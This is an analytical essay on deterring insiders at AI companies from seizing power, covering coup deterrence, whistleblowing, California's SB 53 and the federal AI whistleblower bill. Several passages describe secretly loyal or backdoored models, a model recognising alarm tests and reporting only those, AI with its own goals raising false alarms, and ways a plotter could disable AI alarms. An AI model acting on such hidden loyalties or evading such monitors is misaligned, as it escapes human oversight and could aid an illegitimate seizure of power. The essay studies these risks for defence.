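A safeguard that makes a coup less likely to succeed can still provoke one if it causes enough resentment. Suppose a general would gain as much from a successful coup as he would lose from a failed one, and failure is certain to be punished. He needs a 50 per cent chance of success to rebel, so he stays loyal at 45 per cent. The president then creates a new guard, which lowers his chance to 40 per cent but angers him so much that winning becomes worth twice as much to him. He now needs only a 33 per cent chance, so he rebels.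 A company that suddenly put hostile monitors over its senior researchers could make the same mistake, especially if the monitors made a takeover only slightly less likely to succeed.

However, when success would be permanent, preventing successes matters more than preventing attempts. A president might reasonably accept more coup attempts in return for fewer successes, and so might a society worried about AI. For example, if counterbalancing raised the number of attempts from 10 to 12 but cut the success rate from 50 to 25 per cent, the expected number of successful coups would fall from five to three.

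### Penalties from abroad

Foreign governments can punish coup plotters even when courts at home cannot. Regional organisations such as the African Union suspend member states after coups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American policymakers, explains that Section 7008 of the annual US foreign aid law prohibits direct assistance after a military coup removes a country's leader, though the US government can waive the ban on national security grounds.

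Foreign punishment weakens as coup plotters gain control. The Council on Foreign Relations says isolating them is essential while there is still a chance of reversing the coup. Once they are firmly in power, it recommends negotiating with them and preparing to make concessions, because the United States may want military bases, intelligence and a say in the transition. It also warns that new rulers can turn to other partners, such as China and Russia. A plotter who foresees this would expect foreign punishment to be severe for a few weeks and negotiable afterwards.

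These sanctions also mostly hurt people who had no part in the coup, though the general who seized power may lose some foreign aid.

The long decline in coups does not by itself show that such penalties work. On the Media reports roughly 12 attempts a year in the 1960s and no more than three by 2016. Most international rules against coups date from the 1990s or later, when attempts were already less common than at their mid-1960s peak. Baker and colleagues found that economic growth, income and democracy explained only part of the decline. Foreign penalties may have contributed to the rest, but so may the end of the Cold War and other changes over the same years.

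### Paying soldiers to stay loyal

Governments can also give soldiers more to lose. In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, Besley and Robinson (2010) studied how a civilian government can build an effective army without being overthrown by it. Amegashie (2014) explains in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* that their model has two periods. If the government can commit to good pay in the second period, it offers an "efficiency wage" high enough to make loyalty worthwhile. Otherwise, it keeps the army small.

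Soldiers weigh a coup against what they expect to get if they stay loyal. If they expect the government to cut their pay once the danger has passed, they have little reason to pass up a good chance to take power. A government that can't make a binding promise to maintain their pay can keep the army small instead of relying on a promise soldiers wouldn't believe.

The required wage can become impossibly large as the prize grows. Write w for the value of staying loyal, measured from the same starting point as the gain and the punishment. If failure is always punished, a soldier stays loyal when

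w ≥ qG − (1 − q)S

Suppose the chance of success (q) is 50 per cent and the punishment (S) is 100. If the prize (G) is worth 120, a loyalty payment worth 10 is enough. A prize worth 600 requires a payment worth 250, and a prize worth 60,000 requires one worth 29,950. When the prize is very large, the punishment hardly reduces the required payment, which is close to the chance of success multiplied by the prize.

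In Amegashie's model, coups always succeed, so punishment has no effect and soldiers stay loyal only if the ruler gives them enough. Amegashie notes that in earlier models, including Besley and Robinson's, a stronger army can demand more. But he finds that when citizens may revolt, a ruler might pay a weaker army more to secure its help against them.

An AI company that tried to buy its senior insiders' loyalty would likewise have to pay more as its models became more powerful. Staff may also doubt its promises. If they expect AI to replace them within two years, they have little reason to count on high salaries after that. Besley and Robinson's other option, a smaller army, corresponds to giving fewer people access to dangerous capabilities or not building those capabilities.

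### The coups that nobody attempted

The biggest problem with all this evidence is that deterred coups leave no record. Suppose 1,000 officers seriously consider taking power. Fear of prison stops 900 of them, the other 100 try, and 50 succeed. A dataset would show 100 attempts and 50 successes, just as it would if only 100 officers had considered a coup and fear of prison had stopped none of them.

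Plots that governments uncover fill only part of the gap. *Civilian control of the military in Tanzania and Zambia* (Lindemann, 2010) cites a count of 80 successful coups, 108 failed coups and 139 plots in sub-Saharan Africa between 1956 and 2001. Powell and Thyne exclude plots because news organisations often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. Even a perfect list of plots would leave out officers who considered a coup but told nobody because they feared execution.

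Deterrence could still show up indirectly in how often coups are attempted and how often they succeed. If governments made punishment harsher or more certain, plotters should require better odds before acting, so there should be fewer attempts and a higher proportion should succeed. Attempts have become less common. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded, but with so few attempts, a success rate that far above one half could easily be chance. Baker and colleagues describe the success rate as fairly stable over the longer term. Harsher penalties alone would not reduce attempts while leaving the success rate stable, but they might if governments had also become harder to overthrow.

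The rarity of coups in rich democracies suggests that something other than the severity of punishment can restrain insiders. Of the 457 coup attempts Powell and Thyne recorded, only 12 were in Europe, and a third of those succeeded. An ambitious general would have much to gain from ruling France or Britain, yet no wave of coups followed when Western European countries abolished the death penalty. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Democracy and Coups*, people in advanced democracies agree so strongly that coups are wrong that few even consider one.

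In stable democracies, norms against coups and poor odds of success reinforce each other. A general who expects other officers to find a coup outrageous also expects them to refuse to join, so even if he has no scruples, he has reason to think it would fail. The threat of punishment may also deter him, because a stable state is likely to catch and try those who fail. The data cannot show how much each factor matters, because stable democracies usually have all three.

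*Democracy and Coups* stresses that norms of civilian control take time and hard work to build, and depend on powerful people refusing opportunities to take more power. AI companies have had far less time than national armies to develop such norms. A company's staff may agree that nobody should use its models to overthrow the government, but have no shared view on whether the chief executive may train those models to favour the company, or on when an urgent order becomes unlawful.

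### When a plotter needs fewer helpers

Most of these restraints, including counterbalancing and norms, depend on plotters needing other people. In Tokyo in 1936, for example, the rebels' troops deserted once the army turned against them.

If obedient AI replaced the people a leader needs for a coup, he would no longer have to convince them that it would succeed. Suppose a general would gain 100 times what he could lose, but his officers would gain only as much as they could lose. If failure is certain to be punished, he would try with a 1 per cent chance of success, while they would wait for a 50 per cent chance. As long as he needs them, their caution restrains him too. With AI in their place, he could go ahead at a 1 per cent chance, and there would be fewer people who might report him.

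The history of coups may make AI insiders look easier to restrain than they will be. Coup leaders have usually had to win over everyone they needed, including the most reluctant. About half of coup attempts have succeeded, and that rate may reflect the caution of those reluctant supporters more than the leaders' own. Forethought's fictional Dr Reeves has no such supporters to win over once AI systems have replaced his researchers.

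Coup leaders, however, have had advantages that an AI insider would lack. They commanded trained soldiers in countries where coups had often worked, and they could learn from earlier attempts. An insider at an AI company would have to gain control of armed force, or make it irrelevant, by a method nobody has tried. For now, the AI insider has the harder task. Keeping weapons, data centres and the training of powerful models dependent on people who can refuse to cooperate would do more to keep it hard than longer prison sentences would.

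## Whistleblowing and the chance of being caught

The officers and engineers a plotter depends on can report the plot as well as refuse to help. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing inside an organisation to someone who can act on it. The whistleblower does not punish anyone, and a report achieves nothing if the recipient ignores it. But a report after a failed attempt raises c, the chance of punishment after failure, and a report during an attempt can stop it, which lowers q, the chance of success. Stopping an attempt is more useful, because it works even against an insider who isn't afraid of prison.

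### Fifty colleagues, five or one

Suppose n colleagues know enough to recognise a plot, and each has a chance r of reporting it in time, whatever the others do. Each stays silent with probability 1 − r, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance that at least one reports the plot is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

If each colleague independently has only a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of fifty will report is 92 per cent. With five colleagues it falls to 23 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent.

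The table applies these figures to Dr Reeves, the fictional project leader, who values control at 200 and would lose 100 if punished. Suppose that if nobody reports his plan, it has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the authorities punish him half the time when it fails. A report always stops the plan and sends him to prison.

| Colleagues who know | Chance of a report | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected punishment |
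|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 5% | 9 | 94 |
| 5 | 23% | 46% | 93 | 38 |
| 1 | 5% | 57% | 114 | 24 |
| None | 0% | 60% | 120 | 20 |

Reeves stays honest with fifty colleagues but goes ahead with five, although the penalty and each colleague's willingness to report him are the same. If he valued control at 10,000, he would try even with fifty colleagues, but he would fail about 95 times in 100.

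Reeves moves from the top of the table to the bottom when he replaces his researchers with AI systems. Forethought notes that AI could also develop weapons without "any human workers who might whistleblow". Because n includes only people who know enough to report, a leader could achieve much the same without dismissing anyone, by moving people to work where they see nothing suspicious. Forethought therefore wants a significant number of a project's employees to know what its AI can do and who is using it.

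### Fear, loyalty and waiting for someone else

The formula assumes that colleagues decide independently, but in an office they rarely do. If one engineer is afraid to report because the company sacked the last person who did, the others are probably afraid for the same reason. Suppose that in half of all companies each colleague has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, and in the other half nobody would report. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of fifty colleagues reports falls from 92 per cent to about 50 per cent. With five colleagues it falls only from 23 to 20 per cent, so shared fear makes the most difference in large groups, where the formula gives the highest chance of a report.

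Loyalty has a similar effect, because a plotter can choose whom to tell. Telling five confidants who each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting is about as risky as telling one ordinary colleague who has a 5 per cent chance. An accomplice may also stay silent for fear of prosecution, though an offer of leniency could reduce that fear.

People may also stay silent because they expect someone else to speak, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose every colleague wants the plot stopped, but reporting it would harm each of them half as much as stopping it would benefit them. A sole witness would report it. Two witnesses would each prefer the other to do it. If each reports half the time, neither can do better by changing course, and the chance of at least one report is 75 per cent. At the equivalent balance, that chance falls to 58 per cent with five witnesses and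 51 per cent with fifty.

In this model, extra witnesses make a report less likely, whereas the formula predicts they make it more likely. Real colleagues don't calculate like this, and some would speak up regardless of what the others did. A company can reduce the problem by making particular people responsible for reporting certain warning signs, so that they can't assume it is someone else's job.

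### How much fraud comes to light

Nobody has measured how often AI staff would report a plot to seize control. The nearest evidence comes from company fraud, which insiders also commit and conceal. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined every reported fraud in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played important roles in exposing the frauds, and obvious watchdogs such as auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission were not enough. People were more likely to report fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

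Most corporate fraud apparently goes undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed. These companies had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists scrutinised them more closely. This exposed three times as much fraud as in other companies, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, ordinary scrutiny finds at most about a third of fraud. Estimates of the share detected range from 29 to 52 per cent, depending on how one defines fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales conclude that about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud each year.

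Fraud often needs several people and usually leaves financial records that a new auditor can read. A secret loyalty might need only one person and leave no trace that a human could recognise, so its detection rate could easily be lower than a third.

### Whether whistleblowers deter fraud

Since 2011, the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. The programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act, had paid out more than $1.3 billion in 328 awards by 2022. These payments show that people send in useful tips, but not that the programme reduces fraud.

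To find out, Berger and Lee compared companies for which the threat was new in 2011 with companies that had already faced a similar one. Some American states already had laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state, including fraud by companies in which the state's pension funds had invested. Berger and Lee used the F-score, which estimates from a company's accounts how likely it is to be manipulating them. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent in the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The earlier state laws had reduced it by 11.5 per cent, and by more where whistleblowers could earn more.

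The comparison is clever, but the F-score measures warning signs rather than proven fraud. If the effect is real, it is valuable for accounting fraud, even though most of the fraud would still take place. If a law deterred a fifth of the insiders who would otherwise try to seize control, society would still need another way to stop the rest.

Whistleblowers can also change the behaviour of the companies they accuse. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) followed 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the government of retaliation for whistleblowing between 2003 and 2010. For at least two years afterwards, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde explains that managers learn from a complaint that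 regulators may look at them more closely. As POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* points out, the study leaves out whistleblowers who did not file a retaliation complaint, so it may describe only the most bitter disputes. It also measures reform after an accusation, which someone who had already seized control would have no need to undertake.

The largest savings appear in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue someone who has cheated the government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied four groups of successful lawsuits, each about one type of overcharging. For each group, he used spending on similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect to estimate what Medicare would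 otherwise have spent. The settlements came to $1.9 billion. Over five years, Medicare spent $18.9 billion less on the disputed treatments than he estimated it would have without the lawsuits, after subtracting increases in spending on substitutes. In 2018 federal agencies spent less than $108.5 million on all such cases.

Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, and the savings per dollar of settlement varied widely between them. He measured what these lawsuits achieved under the existing law, so his figures don't measure how much fraud there would be if whistleblowers could not sue. On the other hand, they leave out any other kinds of fraud that the lawsuits discouraged.

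These reward schemes would need a different formula to work against a seizure of control. They pay whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, so a whistleblower earns more once the fraud has grown large. The most valuable report of a takeover would come before the insider had taken anything, when there might be no money to share. A government could instead promise a fixed sum for evidence that stops an attempt. The sum could be very large and still be small compared with the harm, but a sum that large would also attract more false accusations.

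### A leak from Liechtenstein

An employee of LGT Bank in Liechtenstein copied customer records and sold them to German intelligence. In 2008 the records led to an investigation of the head of Germany's postal company, and about 800 more people came under suspicion in the following weeks. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper used this and later leaks to test whether a greater risk of exposure deters tax evaders and the banks that help them.

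According to *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022), the Max Planck Society's description of the study, shares in Swiss banks involved in tax evasion fell by 2.2 per cent within days, after adjusting for market movements, while shares in Swiss banks with no such involvement did not fall. Shares in the banks that American prosecutors later investigated fell by 6.1 per cent. Deposits in tax havens also fell by more than 10 per cent compared with deposits elsewhere, so customers as well as investors seem to have responded.

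The Max Planck Society reports that later leaks, including the 2016 Panama Papers, had no significant effect on share prices, whereas Johannesen and Stolper describe the later effects as similar but smaller. Either result fits their explanation that the first leak revealed a risk people had ignored, and later ones added little to what people knew. An AI project might get the same benefit if one employee exposed a plot and everyone could see that the report had worked. But people learned from the LGT leak because tax evasion carried on and the authorities survived to investigate it. If the first attempt to seize control succeeded, there might be no second case where the lesson could be applied.

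### Legal protection for AI employees

In December 2026 an employee who reported a dangerous plan inside an American AI company would depend on a patchwork of laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, though general employment law also matters in both states. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is only a bill. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU directive on whistleblowers to breaches of the Act.

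| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Damages, legal fees, court orders; state fines up to $10,000 |
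| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
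| EU directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, managers, and relatives at risk of retaliation | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

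None of these laws pays whistleblowers a reward. At best, whistleblowers recover what they lost, or somewhat more under the federal bill, usually after a long dispute.

SB 53 has a gap that matters for seizures of control. Its definition of a catastrophic risk, given in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a cyberattack or murder that a person directs the model to commit falls outside the definition, whatever its scale. So if a chief executive ordered a model to hack the army's drones, the danger might not count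 as a catastrophic risk.

An employee who discovered that order would still have some protection, because hacking the army is a crime and California's general law protects any employee who reports a crime to a government agency. But earlier steps may be legal. Forethought observes, for example, that inserting a secret loyalty may break no law. An employee who reported one might have to argue that it made the company's published safety framework misleading, which is a breach of SB 53 for the largest developers. Few engineers would be confident enough in that argument to risk their jobs.

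### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, restricted the new protections to employees in safety roles and shortened the list of dangers they could report. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that a whistleblower would have to predict the future to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the changes.

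Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower law. He argued that protecting too many people might lead to more misuse, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. False or malicious reports harm innocent people, and a company flooded with them might miss a true one. But leaving out contractors is hard to justify on these grounds. The Institute for Law & AI notes that AI companies often use contractors for safety testing, so contractors may be the first to see a danger.

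SB 53, as published by FindLaw, protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities "pose" a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to wait for a disaster, although the disaster they fear has to be enormous. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when its comparison with other industries lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs.

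SB 53 also helps employees who go to court. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the maximum state fine of $10,000 would hardly deter retaliation by itself, since it is 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the revenue above which the Act counts a company as a large developer.

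### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would do more for someone who discovered a secret loyalty. It covers dangers to national security as well as public safety, sets no minimum number of deaths, and lets a whistleblower report to any member of Congress. Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with support from both parties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

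Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several weaknesses. If no law has been broken, the whistleblower must show both that the danger exists and that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The company could then cite almost any response as a defence. A chief executive accused of planting a secret loyalty might order an internal audit, using AI systems he controls, and call that appropriate.

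The bill also omits some outside evaluators. For example, a researcher at an independent organisation who tests a company's model under an unpaid partnership is neither the company's employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. They would also fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $500 million, which is 50,000 times California's maximum.

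### Two million dollars for silence

An employer can punish a whistleblower much faster than a court can punish the wrongdoer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had already earned nearly $2 million in equity. Sayidali and colleagues describe how he risked losing it by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that departing staff could lose all their equity unless they signed, and that the agreement also forbade them to reveal its existence. OpenAI backed down after journalists exposed the practice.

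Criminologists find that people respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, and this threat was both certain and severe. OpenAI already controlled the shares, and an employee who refused to sign would have identified themselves, so the company would not have had to catch anyone or convince a jury. The employee could also expect little personal gain from speaking. The threat of punishment is therefore much better suited to silencing honest staff than to restraining a leader who hopes to rule a country.

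If a colleague would lose $2 million by reporting a plot, and thinks the report has a 10 per cent chance of stopping it, they will report only if they value stopping the plot at more than $20 million. Many people would value it at far more if they were sure the plot was real. But an early warning sign might have only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being part of a real plot, which would raise the required value to $2 billion.

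SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's could no longer lawfully keep them from going to the attorney general. The law does not expressly protect public criticism and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, does not address loss of equity. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether damages include shares an employee has yet to earn.

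Dismissal remains a more ordinary threat. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported in October that three former OpenAI workers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI replied that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings expose the danger of self-regulation. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may conclude that speaking up is risky, so even a justified dismissal can lower r.

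Yet AI insiders do talk. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. They spoke to a journalist, although neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly protects doing so. Their willingness suggests that r may be well above 5 per cent for a worry that many colleagues share. A secret that only three people know is different, because the plotter can more easily work out who revealed it.

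### Alarms raised by AI systems

If AI systems replace the colleagues who might report a plot, perhaps the systems could report it instead. Forethought proposes configuring them to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Refusal alone would leave the plotter free to try another system. An AI system also has no career or finances to risk, so one that reliably recognised and reported plots would be a better safeguard than dozens of employees who are afraid to speak up.

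More copies of the same AI system would add little to the chance of a report. If a thousand human colleagues each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting, at least one almost certainly would. But a thousand identical AI systems might share a blind spot or a secret loyalty, and the chance that any of them reported could then be no higher than for a single system. Systems from rival companies would be more independent, unless the companies had trained them on the same data or copied the same flawed instructions.

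False alarms are a serious problem because real plots are rare. Suppose a company's staff send its AI systems a million requests a month, and one is part of a plot. An alarm that catches 99 per cent of plots, but also goes off for one innocent request in a thousand, would produce about 1,000 false alerts and one true one. The people who receive them might stop reading carefully after the first few hundred. A second check could remove 99 per cent of the false alerts, leaving about ten, which investigators could manage, but only if it made different mistakes from the first.

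Forethought explains why these mistakes are likely. Planning a coup can look like lobbying, and a search for weaknesses in military software may be the first step toward repairing them. A plotter can also spread the work over many conversations that each seem innocent. Forethought therefore recommends that projects keep logs and review patterns of use over time, alongside each user's role and duties. Reviewers who knew that an executive had asked for the army's command structure, a list of generals and an unmonitored copy of the model would have more evidence than an AI system that saw only one of those requests.

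An alarm is also useless if the plotter can switch it off. A chief executive might retrain the model to ignore his own requests, or have the alerts sent to a friendly lawyer. He could also claim, perhaps correctly, that the alarm leaked trade secrets. Outsiders would therefore need to receive the alerts directly and approve any change in how the system sends them. They could test the alarm by sending fake requests for help with a coup, without warning the company, and checking that the alerts arrived. A secretly loyal model might still recognise the tests and report only those, so passing them would not prove that it would report the person it serves.

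Whoever controls the alarm also gains some power. A rival executive, a foreign hacker, or an AI system with its own goals could use a false alarm to have an innocent leader removed. An alarm should therefore start an investigation by people with access to the original records, rather than trigger an arrest or a transfer of control.

### Reporting the plot to the plotter

Reporting is most dangerous for an employee when the report reaches the person seizing power. SB 53 requires large AI companies to provide an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Under FindLaw's text of the law, an officer or director accused in a report is excluded from receiving it. This exception helps only if the employee knows whom to accuse. A researcher who found a backdoor but didn't know who ordered it would name nobody, and the company would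 share the report with every officer, including the one who ordered the backdoor.

The Institute for Law & AI also points out that the Act does not stop an executive who might be the subject of a report from running the reporting channel, and does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous author. If only four people had access to the relevant code, the executive would soon find the author.

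Suppose fifty colleagues each have a 5 per cent chance of reporting a plot, but half of all reports go to the plotter, who silences everyone else as soon as he receives one. The chance that an outsider hears of the plot is 46 per cent, compared with 92 per cent if every report went to an outsider, because an outsider hears of it only if the first report doesn't go to the plotter. Legal protection would encourage more colleagues to report, but could not raise that chance above 50 per cent as long as half the reports went to the plotter.

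An employee can bypass a corrupt chief executive by reporting to the state attorney general. A corrupt president is harder to bypass, because the president appoints the federal attorney general and can dismiss the heads of many agencies. When information is too sensitive to publish, Forethought recommends sharing it with several trusted groups, including officials, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties, so that no single recipient can suppress it. The federal bill's protection for reports to any member of Congress would help for the same reason.

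Whistleblowing would be harder still in Project Prometheus, Reeves's government programme. Its work would presumably be secret, so a researcher could not simply go to a newspaper, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A researcher who noticed a strange pattern in the newest models would naturally tell Reeves, as head of the project. Reeves would promise to look into it but cancel the researcher's access the same day.

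## Dismissal as a punishment and as a loss of access

Reeves can stop the researcher within a day because an employer needs no court to cancel someone's access. A company can use the same power against an insider who plans to seize control. Dismissal punishes that person by taking away their pay, unvested shares and reputation. It also incapacitates them by cutting off their access to the models, code and computing power the plan depends on.

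The threat of being fired does little to deter someone who expects to gain far more from seizing control than they would lose with their job. But being fired also ends their access. If their plan needs a year of access to the training code and they are dismissed before the year is up, the plan fails however strong their motive.

The company does have to dismiss the insider before the tampering is complete. If it has a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing the tampering and dismissing the culprit, an insider who needs twelve months has a 54 per cent chance of lasting that long. Raising the monthly chance to 20 per cent cuts this to 7 per cent. But even at that higher rate, an insider whose AI workforce can finish in two months would have a 64 per cent chance. As AI speeds up the work, companies will need to notice tampering sooner.

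Dismissal also comes too late once the plan no longer depends on the job. A former employee with a copy of the model on a private server can carry on without access to the company's systems. If they have already trained a secret loyalty into the company's AI, the AI might keep serving them and even restore their access.

A company can suspend an employee on full pay while it investigates, which removes their access without punishing them. If the suspicion is mistaken, the employee has a few unpleasant weeks but keeps their career, so the company can act on weaker evidence than it would need to fire them. It should cut off access before telling the employee, because someone who expects to be fired soon has a reason to act while they still have access.

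### Paying people enough to fear dismissal

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government could stop its officials from taking bribes. One of their answers was to check on officials and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the post would cost them more than a bribe was worth. An official about to retire has few wages left to lose, so they also proposed a pension that dishonest officials would forfeit. Governments have paid soldiers generously to keep them loyal for the same reason.

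Unvested shares, which a company has promised but employees receive only if they stay, have much the same effect at AI companies. Suppose an engineer has $20 million in unvested shares and a 50% chance of being caught and dismissed for misconduct. The expected loss is $10 million, so the threat deters any misconduct worth less than that to the engineer. At the same chance of being caught, deterring misconduct worth $10 billion would require $20 billion in unvested shares.

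If the engineer would get the $10 billion only by succeeding, a smaller stake would deter them. With a one-in-ten chance of success and certain dismissal after failure, about $1.1 billion would be enough, but few employees have that much either.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 shows how large these stakes have become. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40* (Fore, 2026) puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion at the offer price, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Each of the seven founders holds about $19.9 billion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million.

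The founders therefore hold almost exactly the $20 billion in the example. But the estimates combine unvested shares with shares that people already own, and dismissal normally takes away only the unvested ones. Employees can also sell their shares. According to Fore, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent on the first day and become eligible to sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with the average holding could then have nearly $20 million in cash that their employer could not take back.

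### Why companies still watch their staff

In the model proposed in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984), the threat of dismissal would have no effect on workers who could immediately get an equally good job, because they would lose nothing by being fired. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, and a rival that replaced a dismissed researcher's lost shares would cancel most of the punishment. The model leaves out the stigma of having been fired for misconduct, which might make some rivals unwilling to hire the researcher.

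The model also implies that the threat of dismissal is a weaker deterrent for people who expect to lose their jobs anyway. Suppose a job is worth $2 million a year more to a researcher than the best alternative. The researcher discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and has a 15 per cent chance each year of losing the job for unrelated reasons. Keeping the job is then worth $2 million ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or $10 million. If automation raises the yearly chance of losing the job to 45 per cent, keeping it is worth only $4 million. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, the largest gain from misconduct that the threat of dismissal can offset falls from $5 million to $2 million.

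In theory, a company could deter cheating without monitoring anyone by making each employee post a large bond, forfeited if the employee is caught. If cheating would gain an employee $1,000 and the company would discover one cheat in a hundred by accident, a bond of $100,000 would be enough. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why companies spend heavily on monitoring instead. Bank of America, for example, employed 20 people to monitor the 3,500 staff of its credit card division. The explanations they found most plausible were that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale.

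Dickens and colleagues also considered the risk that an employer would abuse the bond. Even if forfeited money went to charity, the employer could threaten to forfeit it unless the worker accepted lower pay or worse conditions. They doubted that this worry limits the typical employer much, but it is more serious when the employer may be the criminal. A chief executive who could cancel a colleague's $50 million of unvested shares could use that power to get help with a plot or to punish anyone who reported it. Giving employees more to lose makes them easier to restrain, but it also gives more power to whoever decides on dismissals.

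### What happens to people who are caught

Managers whom regulators blame for fraud nearly always lose their jobs. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement proceedings, 93 per cent had lost their jobs, and most had been explicitly fired. Only 28 per cent faced criminal charges. These managers were much more likely to lose their jobs than to be prosecuted, although for some the dismissal may have come years after the fraud began.

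Managers fare better when the case against them is less formal. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, studied serious cases from 2003 to 2015, including private lawsuits, corrected accounts and regulators' actions. Companies fired 39 per cent of the managers involved, and 64 per cent of those found new work, usually at small private companies. On average, the misconduct gained a manager $10 million and its discovery cost $26.7 million, mostly in lost earnings and falling share values. About a quarter still gained more than they lost. The estimates leave out disgrace and some managers who were under criminal investigation, so they understate the worst outcomes.

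Financial advisers dismissed for misconduct often move to another company and continue working as advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) examined the records of about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015.

| Over the following year | After misconduct | Without misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Left their company | 48% | 19% |
| Of those who left, found another job in the industry | 44% | 52% |
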